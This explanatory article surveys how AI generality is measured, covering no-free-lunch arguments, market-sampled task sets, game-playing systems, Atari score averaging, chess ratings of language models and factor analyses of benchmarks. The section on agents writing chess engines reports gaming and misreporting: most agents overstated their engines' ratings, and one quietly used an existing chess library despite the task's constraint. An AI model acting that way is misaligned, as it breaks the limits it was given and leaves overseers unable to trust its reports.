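LeCun had made the same case on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that the term really means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He added that people are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore every possible continuation.

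Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which resemble an idealised computer that can run any program. He argued that such a system could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Because human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, he also thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess than that they played it imperfectly.

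Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither argument is much use for measuring generality. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but it can't learn French unless somebody installs a program that can. Flexibility depends on being able to find the right program, not just on being able to run any program. LeCun's fraction doesn't distinguish between a person, a mouse and Deep Blue, because each can handle almost none of the possible problems.

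Yudkowsky and Soares compare people with other animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can descend miles below the surface. People have flown faster and dived deeper in machines they designed, although their distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. They acknowledge that human abilities are not universal, treat generality as a matter of degree, and admit that nobody has a mature theory of how to measure it.

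These examples are achievements of many people over many generations, and nobody could build a submarine alone, so the comparison with a single whale is a little unfair. Still, it is hard to think of a varied list of learnable tasks on which mice would beat people, even if the people had no tools. When one agent is this far ahead, the ranking hardly depends on which tasks the tester picks. The choice matters much more for agents that are similar in ability or have very different strengths, such as two leading AI models.

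### Problems from the actual world

Most of the problems the theorem counts are ones nobody would want to solve. Suppose a doctor has the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions about each patient and must decide whether to prescribe a drug. There are about a million possible sets of answers, so there are 2 to the power of about a million possible rules. Almost all of these are patternless lists of decisions. By a standard bound that Goldblum and colleagues cite, at most one rule in 1,024 has a program even 11 bits shorter than the full list. A doctor could learn a patternless rule only by seeing every kind of patient.

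Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are highly compressible and share much of their structure across subjects. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained neural networks designed for computer vision on them. The networks learned from the data even though the tables had no spatial structure. The researchers also used the compressed size of the trained networks to calculate guarantees that accounted for most of the networks' accuracy on new data. In another experiment, language models assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones, even before training.

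This is good evidence that one kind of network can learn many kinds of task, but weaker evidence that a single trained system can do them all, since training a network on airline delays doesn't teach it any other task.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that the theorems were never meant to suggest that all problems are equally likely. But he also warns that showing they are not equally likely does not justify any particular method. A method does well when it suits the problems it is applied to. He imagines two scientists who choose between the same learning methods by testing them on held-out data. One picks the method with the best results, and the other picks the one with the worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two do equally well. Hardly anyone would copy the second scientist, so researchers must already be assuming something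 about the problems they will face, though nobody has stated the assumption formally.

Philosophers disagree about whether assumptions about how likely each problem is need a justification. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) quotes Gerhard Schurz's objection that people who treat all problems as equally likely are in effect certain that the world is irregular. It also points out that anyone who prefers a different distribution must give a reason for it.

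A tester can measure generality without settling that dispute, by stating which tasks count and how much, and then trying the agents on new tasks from the same source. Because of the theorem, the tester should not assume that the results will carry over to a different source. The theorem still allows one system to be the best at every task people care about, as long as it does worse than others on some of the remaining problems, most of which are patternless lists.

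### Cognitive tasks, paid work and a real market

Researchers have mainly used three sets of tasks. The first is human cognitive tasks, which Morris and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues and *A Definition of AGI* all use in some form. The second is economically valuable work, as in OpenAI's charter. The third is a sample of jobs from a real market. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) give AI agents freelance projects that clients paid people to do, and count how often the agents' work is at least as good as a human professional's.

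| Task set | Who or what sets the weights | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human cognitive tasks | Researchers, often by giving each domain the same weight | Physical work, and useful tasks people can't do |
| Economically valuable work | Prices and wages | Unpaid work, such as looking after a relative |
| Sampled freelance projects | The mix of projects that clients pay for | Work that clients don't buy from remote freelancers |

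The choice of tasks can make the same generation of AI look advanced or nearly useless. In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of 57%, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%. Dan Hendrycks worked on both papers, so the gap is unlikely to come from different views of AI.

Part of the explanation is that the AGI Score measures abilities separately, while a client needs the whole project done well. If the steps of a ten-step project are independent, an agent that gets each one right 70% of the time will complete about 3% of such projects. At 92% per step, it will complete about 43%.

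Scores on the index have since risen by almost as much as in that example. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that its new model scored 41.3% at high effort in November 2026, while the other models in the comparison scored between 17.9% and 21.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% and its closest competitor scored 67.7%. Fable 5.2 leads on both, but it appears about twice as good as its rivals only on the index's freelance projects.

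Sampling also answers the objection that nobody could test an ever-growing set of tasks. A tester can estimate success across a market from a random sample of its projects, just as pollsters estimate a country's opinions by questioning about a thousand people.

An agent's score on a market sample of projects depends on whether we count projects or money. If nine projects pay $100 each and a tenth pays $5,000, an agent that completes only the nine small ones has done 90% of the projects but earned about 15% of the total pay. Either percentage is an average, so it doesn't show how evenly the agent performs across different kinds of work.

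The market will also change in response to AI. Once clients can get a simple logo from a model for almost nothing, they may stop hiring freelancers to draw one. A new sample would then contain more of the work that AI still does badly, so an unchanged model's score could fall. Keeping the old sample makes scores comparable over time, but the sample gradually stops representing the work people are paid for.

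### Measuring generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would keep generality and drop intelligence, which is almost the reverse of what Goldfeder and colleagues recommend. They think tests of intelligence usually rest on three assumptions: that a system should do many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that explains success. They defend only the first. As evidence, they show that models' results on the ARC puzzles differ considerably from their results on LMArena, where people choose the answers they prefer. This shows that ARC is a poor guide to people's preferences, but a sound test of reasoning could also fail to predict which answers people like.

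Dhar and colleagues define the generality of a model M as its expected score on a task drawn at random:

G(M) = E[f(t)], with t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of drawing each task. The formula is a weighted average of the scores, so it combines performance with flexibility. In the earlier example with five tasks, if all the tasks are equally likely, the specialist scores 0.28 and the even agent 0.50. If Task 1 instead has a probability of 60% and the others 10% each, the specialist scores 0.64 and the even agent stays at 0.50. The specialist then counts as more general, even though it can do only one task well.

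Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide important differences, and they later add a measure based on difficulty. They intend it to follow Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but their printed formula is different. It calculates how widely the difficulties of the tasks an agent solves are spread around their average. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, an agent that solves every task below 5 and one that solves only the tasks above 5 both get a spread of 3.2, so they count as equally general. The original measure gives the first agent the best possible score and the second the worst.

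In their main formal result, they treat testing as a form of multitask learning, in which a model learns several tasks together, and conclude that testing on n tasks instead of one reduces the error in estimating G(M) by a factor of about √n. This assumes that the tester draws the tasks independently from Q. With m questions per task, they conclude that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm).

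That last rate does not follow from their proof. An earlier step correctly identifies two sources of error, the limited number of questions and the limited number of tasks. Adding questions on the same tasks reduces only the first. Suppose a model's success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and a tester uses 25 tasks with 400 questions each. The limited number of questions adds an error of at most half a point, but the limited number of tasks adds about 6 points. Spreading the same 10,000 questions over 100 tasks would reduce the second error to about 3 points. The factor of √n is correct for a model that has finished training, as long as the error for a single task includes the chance that the task was unrepresentative.

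The assumption of independent draws is harder to satisfy. Test designers usually choose tasks that are interesting, easy to mark or difficult for current models, and a collection of 25 tests may include ten about programming. A model that is good at one of those ten will probably be good at the others, so they provide much less information about G(M) than ten unrelated tasks would. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to satisfying this assumption because its projects come from an existing market, but its results apply to that market, not to every task someone might give an AI.

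Dhar and colleagues also disagree with Goldfeder and colleagues about what to build. Dhar and colleagues argue that narrow systems break easily and are hard to maintain when the work keeps changing, while Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to outperform general systems because they can devote all their resources to one job. Both could be right, but about different employers. A laboratory that needs protein structures every day for years has a stable Q with nearly all its weight on one task, and should probably buy the specialist. A small office that can't predict next month's work has a much broader Q, and may be better off with a general agent that does each job slightly less well.

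## Game-playing systems compared with general agents

Games offer the longest record for measuring how much performance a system loses by being general. Researchers have written programs for single games since the 1950s, and general AI models now play many of the same games. A fair comparison must establish how much of each system stays the same when the game changes.

### From Deep Blue to MuZero

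Deep Blue chose its moves with a search function and an evaluation function, a design that Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and the evaluation function scores each position the search reaches. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each player will choose their best moves. Much the same search would work for draughts, but the evaluation function contained knowledge of chess, so people would have had to write a new one for any other game.

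Go has too many possible games for this approach. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the average number of legal moves at about 250 and the length of a game at about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games of Go and 10¹²³ of chess. AlphaGo sampled promising continuations instead of trying them all, and used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

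AlphaGo's networks first learned by imitating human games. AlphaZero needed only the rules and learned everything else by playing against itself. The same method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, so the Go network could not play chess. MuZero learned its own model of how a game responds to moves and could plan without a copy of the rules, which let DeepMind use it on Atari video games as well as board games. AlphaZero and MuZero both still retrain their networks for each new game, as Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*.

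| System | What could stay the same in a new game | What the new game required |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | The basic search procedure | A new evaluation function, written by people |
| AlphaGo | Search guided by neural networks | Expert games to imitate and newly trained networks |
| AlphaZero | The learning method | The rules and a newly trained network |
| MuZero | The learning method | A chance to practise and a newly trained network |

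### Methods, networks and agents with tools

AlphaZero's learning method mastered three board games, but each trained network plays only one, so whether AlphaZero counts as general depends on whether the name refers to the method or to a network.

In *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) survey many systems, distinguishing flexible methods from flexible networks. DreamerV3 is an extreme case of a flexible method. It used one training configuration for more than 150 tasks but learned separate models for each. Gato is an example of a flexible network, because it used the same weights for Atari games, robotics and language.

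A network that plays many games may still be unable to play a new one. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer learned 41 Atari games with a single set of weights, but its developers trained it further when they tested it on five others. In another experiment, trained networks sometimes failed when researchers switched a familiar Atari game to a different mode. Luo and colleagues describe a study of 120 training configurations in which early training improved play across many game worlds, apparently because the network was learning to use the controls. Later gains were mostly limited to the worlds in the training data and similar ones.

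An agent can also handle a new game by writing programs. Four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon played Minecraft, a game of building and survival, by writing 2,783 small programs. After about 27 hours they defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, without any retraining of the network. The game was set to Easy, and a software library let the agents give high-level commands instead of using a keyboard and mouse. Luo and colleagues report only one such run, so their result doesn't establish how reliably the agents could repeat the win.

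The number of games a system can play therefore depends on whether the tester allows it to train or to write code first.

### How an average can hide failures on Atari

Atari games became a standard test of flexible methods because they differ widely and their scores are easy to record. The usual set has 57 games, each with its own scoring system. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, make the results comparable with the human-normalised score (HNS):

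HNS = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

An agent that plays at random gets 0%, and one that matches the human reference score gets 100%. In *Skiing*, for example, random play scores −17,098.1, the human reference is −4,336.9 and the best possible score is −3,272, so a perfect player would get only 108%. Other games allow scores much further above the human reference, and MuZero reached 27,469% on *Beam Rider*.

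The table compares Agent57 with four other DeepMind agents. NGU (Never Give Up) generates its own reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. R2D2 (bandit) is a variant of R2D2 that adjusts how much weight it gives to distant rewards. The capped mean counts any score above 100% as 100%.

| Agent | Mean | Median | 5th percentile | Capped mean | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 5,662% | 2,382% | 0.03% | 89.9% | 51 |
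| R2D2 (bandit) | 5,462% | 2,358% | 93% | 96.9% | 54 |
| Agent57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 117% | 100% | 57 |
| R2D2 | 4,622% | 1,936% | 50% | 94.3% | 52 |
| NGU | 3,422% | 1,360% | 64% | 95.1% | 51 |

MuZero has the highest mean and median but the lowest capped mean and 5th percentile. *Beam Rider* alone adds about 482 percentage points to its mean. Improving a game from complete failure to human level would add fewer than 2 points, so a developer who wanted a higher mean would gain more by working on a game the agent already plays well.

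The median is less sensitive to a few huge scores, but it doesn't reflect failures either, since an agent's scores could drop to zero on all 28 games below the median without changing it. The 5th percentile is roughly an agent's score on its third- or fourth-worst game, and on this measure MuZero is no better than random play.

Counting the games above human level doesn't show how far a system falls short on the rest. MuZero and NGU both exceeded human level on 51 games, but their capped means imply that on the other six, NGU averaged about 53% of the human score and MuZero about 4%.

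Agent57 was the first deep-learning agent to beat the human score on all 57 games in the Atari benchmark. Earlier agents used a fixed balance between exploring and collecting known rewards, and between immediate and distant rewards. In *Skiing*, penalties come only at the end of a run, so an agent has to give great weight to distant rewards. R2D2 could beat the human score in *Skiing* when set to do this, but the same setting made it unstable across the full set of games. Agent57 trains 32 strategies with different settings and learns which to favour in each game, so nobody has to adjust it by hand.

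This flexibility required extensive training. Agent57 passed 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it needed 78 billion to pass *Skiing*, or about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. Its successor MEME, described in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), learned far more quickly. After 1 billion frames of *Alien*, MEME scored about 83,700 and Agent57 about 3,100. Agent57 reached about 252,900 after 90 billion frames.

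Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues call Agent57 the most general Atari agent. The description fits the training method rather than any single network, because each of the 57 games had its own separately trained network.

### Why different algorithms win different games

In general game-playing competitions, entrants do not know which games their programs will face. Each program receives a game's rules, or a simulator in which it can try out moves, and has to play without its programmers adapting it to the game. The General Video Game AI competition, discussed earlier in connection with difficulty, works this way. Different algorithms win different games in it, so the overall winner is rarely the best at every game.

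Games present different obstacles. A program that samples possible continuations does well if some of them soon reach a reward. This approach offers little guidance in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player may have to take hundreds of actions before scoring. Hidden information creates another difficulty. Li and colleagues explain that AlphaZero's kind of search excels when both players can see the whole board, but cannot produce poker play that is safe against an opponent who knows its strategy. Methods designed to produce such play usually cannot handle games with a very large number of possible moves.

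Li and colleagues tried to find a better all-round algorithm by having Gemini 3.5 Flash write and repeatedly revise search programs. They kept the versions that worked best across 50 games, then compared them with 15 established methods on 19 new games. Every method used the same game-specific information about promising moves and positions, and had 50 milliseconds per move.

The new programs had the best overall rating. They ranked above PUCT, the search rule that AlphaZero uses, in 62% of the new games, and above a later variant called Gumbel AlphaZero in 93%. But they ranked above another method, Score-Bounded search, in only 52%, so despite their better overall rating, they were only slightly more likely than not to outrank it on any particular game.

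Li and colleagues tested their general search programs against dedicated engines in ten classic board and card games, and the engines were much stronger. At medium and high settings, the engines won nearly every game. At the lowest settings, the general programs scored 32–41% in Othello, at most 10% in Go on a small board and at most 7% in chess.

Li and colleagues conclude that a general search method can make better use of knowledge about a game but cannot replace that knowledge. Deep Blue had the same division between its search and its evaluation function. The language model used by Li and colleagues could write new evaluation functions from a game's rules, so people didn't have to, but the results were far below those of specialised engines.

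Language models differ in which games they play well. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* on 147,015 matches among 39 models on Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle. The ten games include chess, poker, bargaining and word association, and each has equal weight in the overall rating. In an earlier round, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same, at 247 and 243. Opus 5 won their match-ups in every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker and bargaining.

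Some models do well across the full range of skills. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the November rating with 424 points and is at or near the top on all six skills that Plomecka and colleagues derive from the results. Its 63-point lead over second-placed Gemini 4 Argon corresponds to winning about 59% of games between the two.

### Chess engines and frontier models in 2026

Google wrote in August 2025 that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every frontier model "without a doubt". The gap is still very large when a model has to choose its own moves. CCRL (2026), which runs tournaments between chess engines, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 in its May blitz list. For general models, the most useful ratings come from games against programs of known strength on Lichess, a large chess website. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was rated about 2,240 on such a scale, GPT-6 Astra about 2,000 and Claude Fable 5.2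 about 1,870.

These figures are approximate. Carbon's rating comes from only 13 games, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2,038 to 2,449. Seven rounds of training raised the rating of QUEEN, the chess-trained language model, from 1,782 to 2,697 on another Lichess-based scale. Bhaskar and colleagues had it play 32 games against eight engines.

The ratings of Stockfish and Carbon are not on the same scale. If they were, the gap of about 1,550 points would mean that Carbon could expect to score one point in roughly 7,500 games. A rating depends on the opponents and playing conditions, so even Stockfish 17.1 has different ratings on different lists. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025) gives it 4,081 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

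Research papers on chess language models are also hard to compare. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveys 13 such papers and finds that only five estimate playing strength, each under different tournament conditions. A 50-point difference between two papers' estimates therefore means very little, though a 1,500-point difference is too large to explain by the choice of opponents.

General models still attempt illegal moves, which an engine never does. Carbon chose a legal move on the first attempt about 99.8% of the time, Astra 99.5% and Fable 5.2 98.2%. If errors are independent and a player makes 40 moves in a game, Astra would attempt at least one illegal move in about 18% of games and Fable 5.2 in about half.

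Tests usually let a model try again, and *Game Arena* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the platform with ten models, counts these forced retries as a measure of reliability. It also uses Stockfish to find where the models' play differed. All of them favoured the Sicilian Defence, a very common opening, and the stronger models pulled ahead only in the middlegame and endgame. Knowledge of a standard opening is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will handle the positions that follow.

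A checking program can prevent most of a language model's illegal chess moves. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) gave checkmate puzzles to RedPajama 3B, a small general language model. It produced a legal move in 19.3% of positions on the first attempt, in 50.8% when allowed ten attempts, and in 95.3% when a program rejected bad answers and explained why. It found a correct move in 2.0% of positions with ten unaided attempts and in 21.2% with the checker. The checker contributed some of this skill, because it also rejected legal moves that did not improve the position.

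Tang also trained a tiny language model, KinGPT, only on chess positions and their best moves. It found a correct move in 84.6% of the puzzle positions, compared with 27.9% for ChessGPT, a model more than 100 times its size trained on chess games, puzzles and websites. A version of KinGPT trained on positions from Stockfish's games instead of puzzles scored 2.2%. That version had far fewer training examples, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of changing the source of the positions. Still, a narrow system's ability may not extend even to chess as a whole.

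### A general model that learned Go

In January 2026, Ma and colleagues tested whether a language model has to become a specialist to play a board game well, as QUEEN and KinGPT might suggest. They used LoGos, a version of the general model Qwen2.5. They first trained it on a mixture of problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and Go positions with step-by-step explanations based on analysis by the Go engine KataGo. They then had LoGos predict moves and rewarded it when its choices and estimated chances of winning agreed with KataGo's.

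On 1,000 Go test positions, LoGos picked one of KataGo's recommended moves 88.6% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34.3%, and a program that imitates beginners scored 67.4%. A program that imitates top amateurs and professionals scored 87.8%, so Ma and colleagues describe LoGos as comparable to professional players.

Learning Go did not noticeably damage its other abilities. Ma and colleagues trained otherwise similar models with different amounts of Go data and tested them on other subjects:

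| Test | No Go data | 10 million Go examples |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 73.2% | 72.9% |
| OmniMath (olympiad mathematics) | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 61.9% | 60.6% |

This is good evidence that a model can gain a strong specialised skill without losing its breadth, at least for one skill and four tests that mostly cover mathematics. It does not show that general reasoning was enough to learn Go, because the models never reached beginner level when the researchers skipped the initial Go training and only rewarded good moves. Much of the knowledge that made the general model strong came from KataGo, a narrow system.

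LoGos was also better at choosing moves than at explaining them. Strong amateur players reviewed 226 of its answers and approved the move in 96.5% of them, but only about 56% of the approved moves came with a correct explanation. The other explanations were wrong or too vague to judge.

### Sampling the games that people play

Go, chess and the Atari collection are a small and unrepresentative sample of games. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI on a sample of all the games people could design and enjoy. They argue that games are simplified versions of real activities and together require nearly every human skill. At least some people can also learn any human game. Ying and colleagues would give more weight to games people are likely to create and share, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure gives most of its weight to very simple environments that few people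 would want to play.

The researchers began with 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and the computer-game shop Steam. They kept popular, highly rated games that a player could try within a few minutes, and had a language model rebuild 100 of them as simple browser games. Human players suggested corrections until each version worked. A new game took about half an hour to make, so the researchers can add more as models improve or existing games leak into training data.

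In the first test, 106 people each played ten of the games for two minutes per game, so each game had about ten or eleven human results. Seven AI models also played two minutes of each game. The harness paused the game every second so the model could look at recent screens, read its notes and choose its next actions. Ying and colleagues set the human median on each game to 100 and combined the models' results with a geometric mean.

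The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. The models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and usually scored 10–30% of the human level on the rest. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules.

As with Fourati's geometric means, the 8.5% figure depends partly on how the researchers treated failures. They raised any score below 1 to 1. A model that scores 30 on 65 games and fails the other 35 completely would have a geometric mean of about 9.1 with a minimum score of 1, but only 4.1 with a minimum of 0.1. Its ordinary average would be about 20. All three are well below the human level, but the apparent gap varies considerably with the minimum score and the type of average.

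The sample is also much narrower than "all human games". It consists of short, casual games that work with a keyboard, and excludes games that need extensive specialist knowledge, such as poker. Stockfish could not play any of the 100 games, but it would still receive the minimum score of 1.

The 8.5% result is a poor guide to what current models would score, because the models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, are now out of date. On ARC-AGI-3, which also uses unfamiliar games, the best score rose from under 1% to 100% during 2026.

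Pausing the game may also have made the models look better than they would in ordinary play. Luo and colleagues describe four other game tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 52 points when the game waited for its answers, but 17.6 when the game kept running. A much smaller model trained for games fell only from about 34 to 29.5. In another test, GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds to respond. It beat a faster model in five of six types of game when the games paused, but when they kept running it averaged 1.5 points out of 100, while the faster model averaged 13.5. A general model can play better than a specialist when the game waits and still lose in ordinary play because it acts too late.

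### Chess engines written by AI agents

A slow model can write a fast program to choose moves instead of choosing each one itself. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) tested this by having AI coding agents write chess engines in many programming languages. The best engines were rated about 1,900–2,100, and all were written in widely used languages that produce fast programs. Of the 29 engines in the main set, 27 passed an audit for copied code and forbidden use of existing engines.

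The agents tested their engines without being told to, checking that the moves were correct and playing games against Stockfish. They were much less reliable at interpreting the results, and most overestimated their engine's rating by 200 to 1,100 points. One agent also quietly relied on an existing chess library when it was supposed to write the engine in CSS, a language for styling web pages.

*Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) describes a chess engine from June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude wrote in about a week under Hogarth's direction. He puts its rating at about 3,200 on the CCRL scale, some 600 points below Stockfish's blitz rating. Hogarth designed the approach and ran the training and testing, so the engine is not entirely Claude's achievement. But a general model wrote the code, and the engine plays far better chess than such models do when they choose the moves themselves.

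In a smaller experiment in 2026, coding agents had three hours on an ordinary computer to build a program that learned Connect Four by playing against itself, as AlphaZero does. The first player can always win this game with perfect play. The programs that Claude Opus 4.7 built won as first player against a perfect opponent in seven of eight trials, while no other agent's programs won more than two. A general agent did the work that DeepMind's researchers had done for AlphaZero, though for a much simpler game.

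A chess engine such as Stockfish still beats any general model that has to choose its own moves. If the model may write code and has enough time, it can build its own engine, but Stockfish is still stronger. If the model may also download software, it can match Stockfish by running it, but the test then measures little more than whether the model can find and run a program. Anyone comparing the two has to state which of these the rules allow.

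Like Deep Blue, Sable can play only chess, but its user can ask Claude to write a program for another game.

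## Whether AI test scores fall on one dimension

General AI models that do well at competition mathematics usually do well at programming and science questions too. By contrast, Stockfish's chess rating can't be used to predict how well it translates text. If scores on different kinds of tests always rose and fell together, one number per model would predict most of its scores, and a separate measure of flexibility would add little.

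Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, provide the best evidence for this view. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 tests of mathematics, coding, vision, web browsing and other areas. They hid some of the scores and tried to predict them from the rest. Their predictions were most accurate when they used two numbers to describe each model. The first tracks overall strength, and all 133 tests count positively towards it.

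Given a model's scores on five well-chosen tests, the method typically predicted its other scores to within about 4 points. When trained only on data from before each model's release, it did almost as well on 27 newer models, with a typical error of 4.8 points. These errors are small, since changing the harness can shift a score by more than 5 points.

### From correlations to a factor

Researchers usually look for such numbers with factor analysis, which starts from a table of correlations. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, calculated correlations among 12 tests for 591 language models. Four of the tests are enough to show the method:

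| | Arithmetic | Mathematics | History | Ambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| History | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Ambiguous sentences | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1 |

The arithmetic test consists of school word problems, and the history test requires close reading of passages about the United States. All six correlations are positive, so a model that scores above average on one test tends to do so on the others.

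A one-factor model tries to explain this with a single hidden quantity, f. It first rescales every test to the same mean and spread, and then treats each score as:

score = loading × f + a part specific to that test

If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. The loadings that best reproduce this table are about 0.80 for arithmetic, 0.88 for mathematics, 0.91 for history and 0.89 for ambiguous sentences. They predict a correlation of 0.80 × 0.91, or 0.73, between arithmetic and history, but the actual correlation is 0.67.

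Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor explains. The four squares average 76%, so one number per model captures about three-quarters of the differences among models on these tests. However, the loadings predict a correlation of 0.71 between the two mathematical tests and 0.81 between the two reading tests, and both actual correlations are higher. Each pair has something extra in common, which a researcher could describe with an additional factor.

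Many studies of AI use a related method, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the largest share of the total variance. PCA doesn't separate out the variance specific to each test, so its percentages tend to be higher. For this table it gives 82%.

### What Spearman found in people

In 1904 Spearman found that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed a single factor, g, to explain this. Many later studies have replicated the finding. According to Ilić and Gignac, the average correlation between mental tests in people is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor explains 40 to 50% of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adds that g predicts educational attainment, job performance and health, and that g factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above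 0.95.

Psychologists still disagree about what produces the correlations. One possibility is a common cause, which Spearman thought of as "mental energy". Later researchers suggested processing speed or a particular network in the brain. If every test had a loading of 0.7 on such a cause, any two tests would correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that overlap between tests could make their scores correlate even without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, unrelated processes, and each test draws on a random 50 of them with equal weight. Two tests will share about 25 processes, which is half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5.

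Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities reinforce one another as a person develops. For example, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. Suppose two abilities have unrelated natural limits, but each ends up above its own limit by a quarter of the other's final level. If the two limits vary equally across a population, the final levels will correlate at (2 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25²), or about 0.47.

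All three explanations therefore predict nearly the same correlations, so a researcher needs other evidence to choose between them. Krakauer separates "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, from "psychological g", a single capacity that causes it. Few people dispute that the pattern exists, but Thomson's and van der Maas's theories both explain it without assuming a single capacity.

### Factor studies of language models

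*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews the early studies of AI. In 2023 a team led by the cognitive scientist Ryan Burnell analysed the scores of 29 language models on HELM, a large public collection of tests. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension was the largest, accounting for 33% of the variance the tests shared. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, which the team expected with so few language models.

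In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on seven tests. The first component explained about 80% of the variance, and the first three explained 96.7%. The team then used these components and the results of weaker models to predict how stronger models would do on complex tasks. These predictions were better than ones based on computing power or model size.

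Ilić and Gignac expected to find four separate abilities from the psychological theory behind the AGI Score, but that model failed. The best-fitting model had a general factor that covered all 12 tests and explained 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller factor for reading and specialist knowledge.

The general factor was therefore stronger than in people, partly because the AI tests were long, with a median of 300 questions, and language models don't get tired. Long tests contain less random error, which allows higher correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63 instead of 0.73. The AI tests also contained only text, while human test batteries usually include spatial problems.

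Later studies disagree about how dominant the first dimension is. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor with 75% of the variance, and Krakauer found a component with 90%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the first component at only about half. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) goes further. It reports that 31 varied tests of 49 leading models had about seven effective dimensions, using this formula:

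effective dimensions = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of variance)

The result would be close to 1 if one component dominated and 31 if all 31 components were equal. The reported figure is 7.12, so the squared shares add up to about 0.14. The largest component's share is therefore at most the square root of 0.14, or about 37%.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
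| Burnell's team, 2023 | 29 | HELM | factor analysis | 33% of shared variance |
| Ruan's team, 2024 | 77 | 7 | PCA | about 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | factor analysis | 65.6% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | tests from 2023 onwards | PCA | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | PCA | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 42 | 4 | PCA | 90% |
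| *The Evaluation Blind Spot* | 49 | 31 | effective dimensions | at most 37% |

The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. The highest percentages come from analyses of only four or five tests, and the lowest from the analysis with the most varied set. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the first component explains 95% of the variance in ten models' results on cybersecurity tasks alone. That result gives little evidence about whether the same models can translate or plan.

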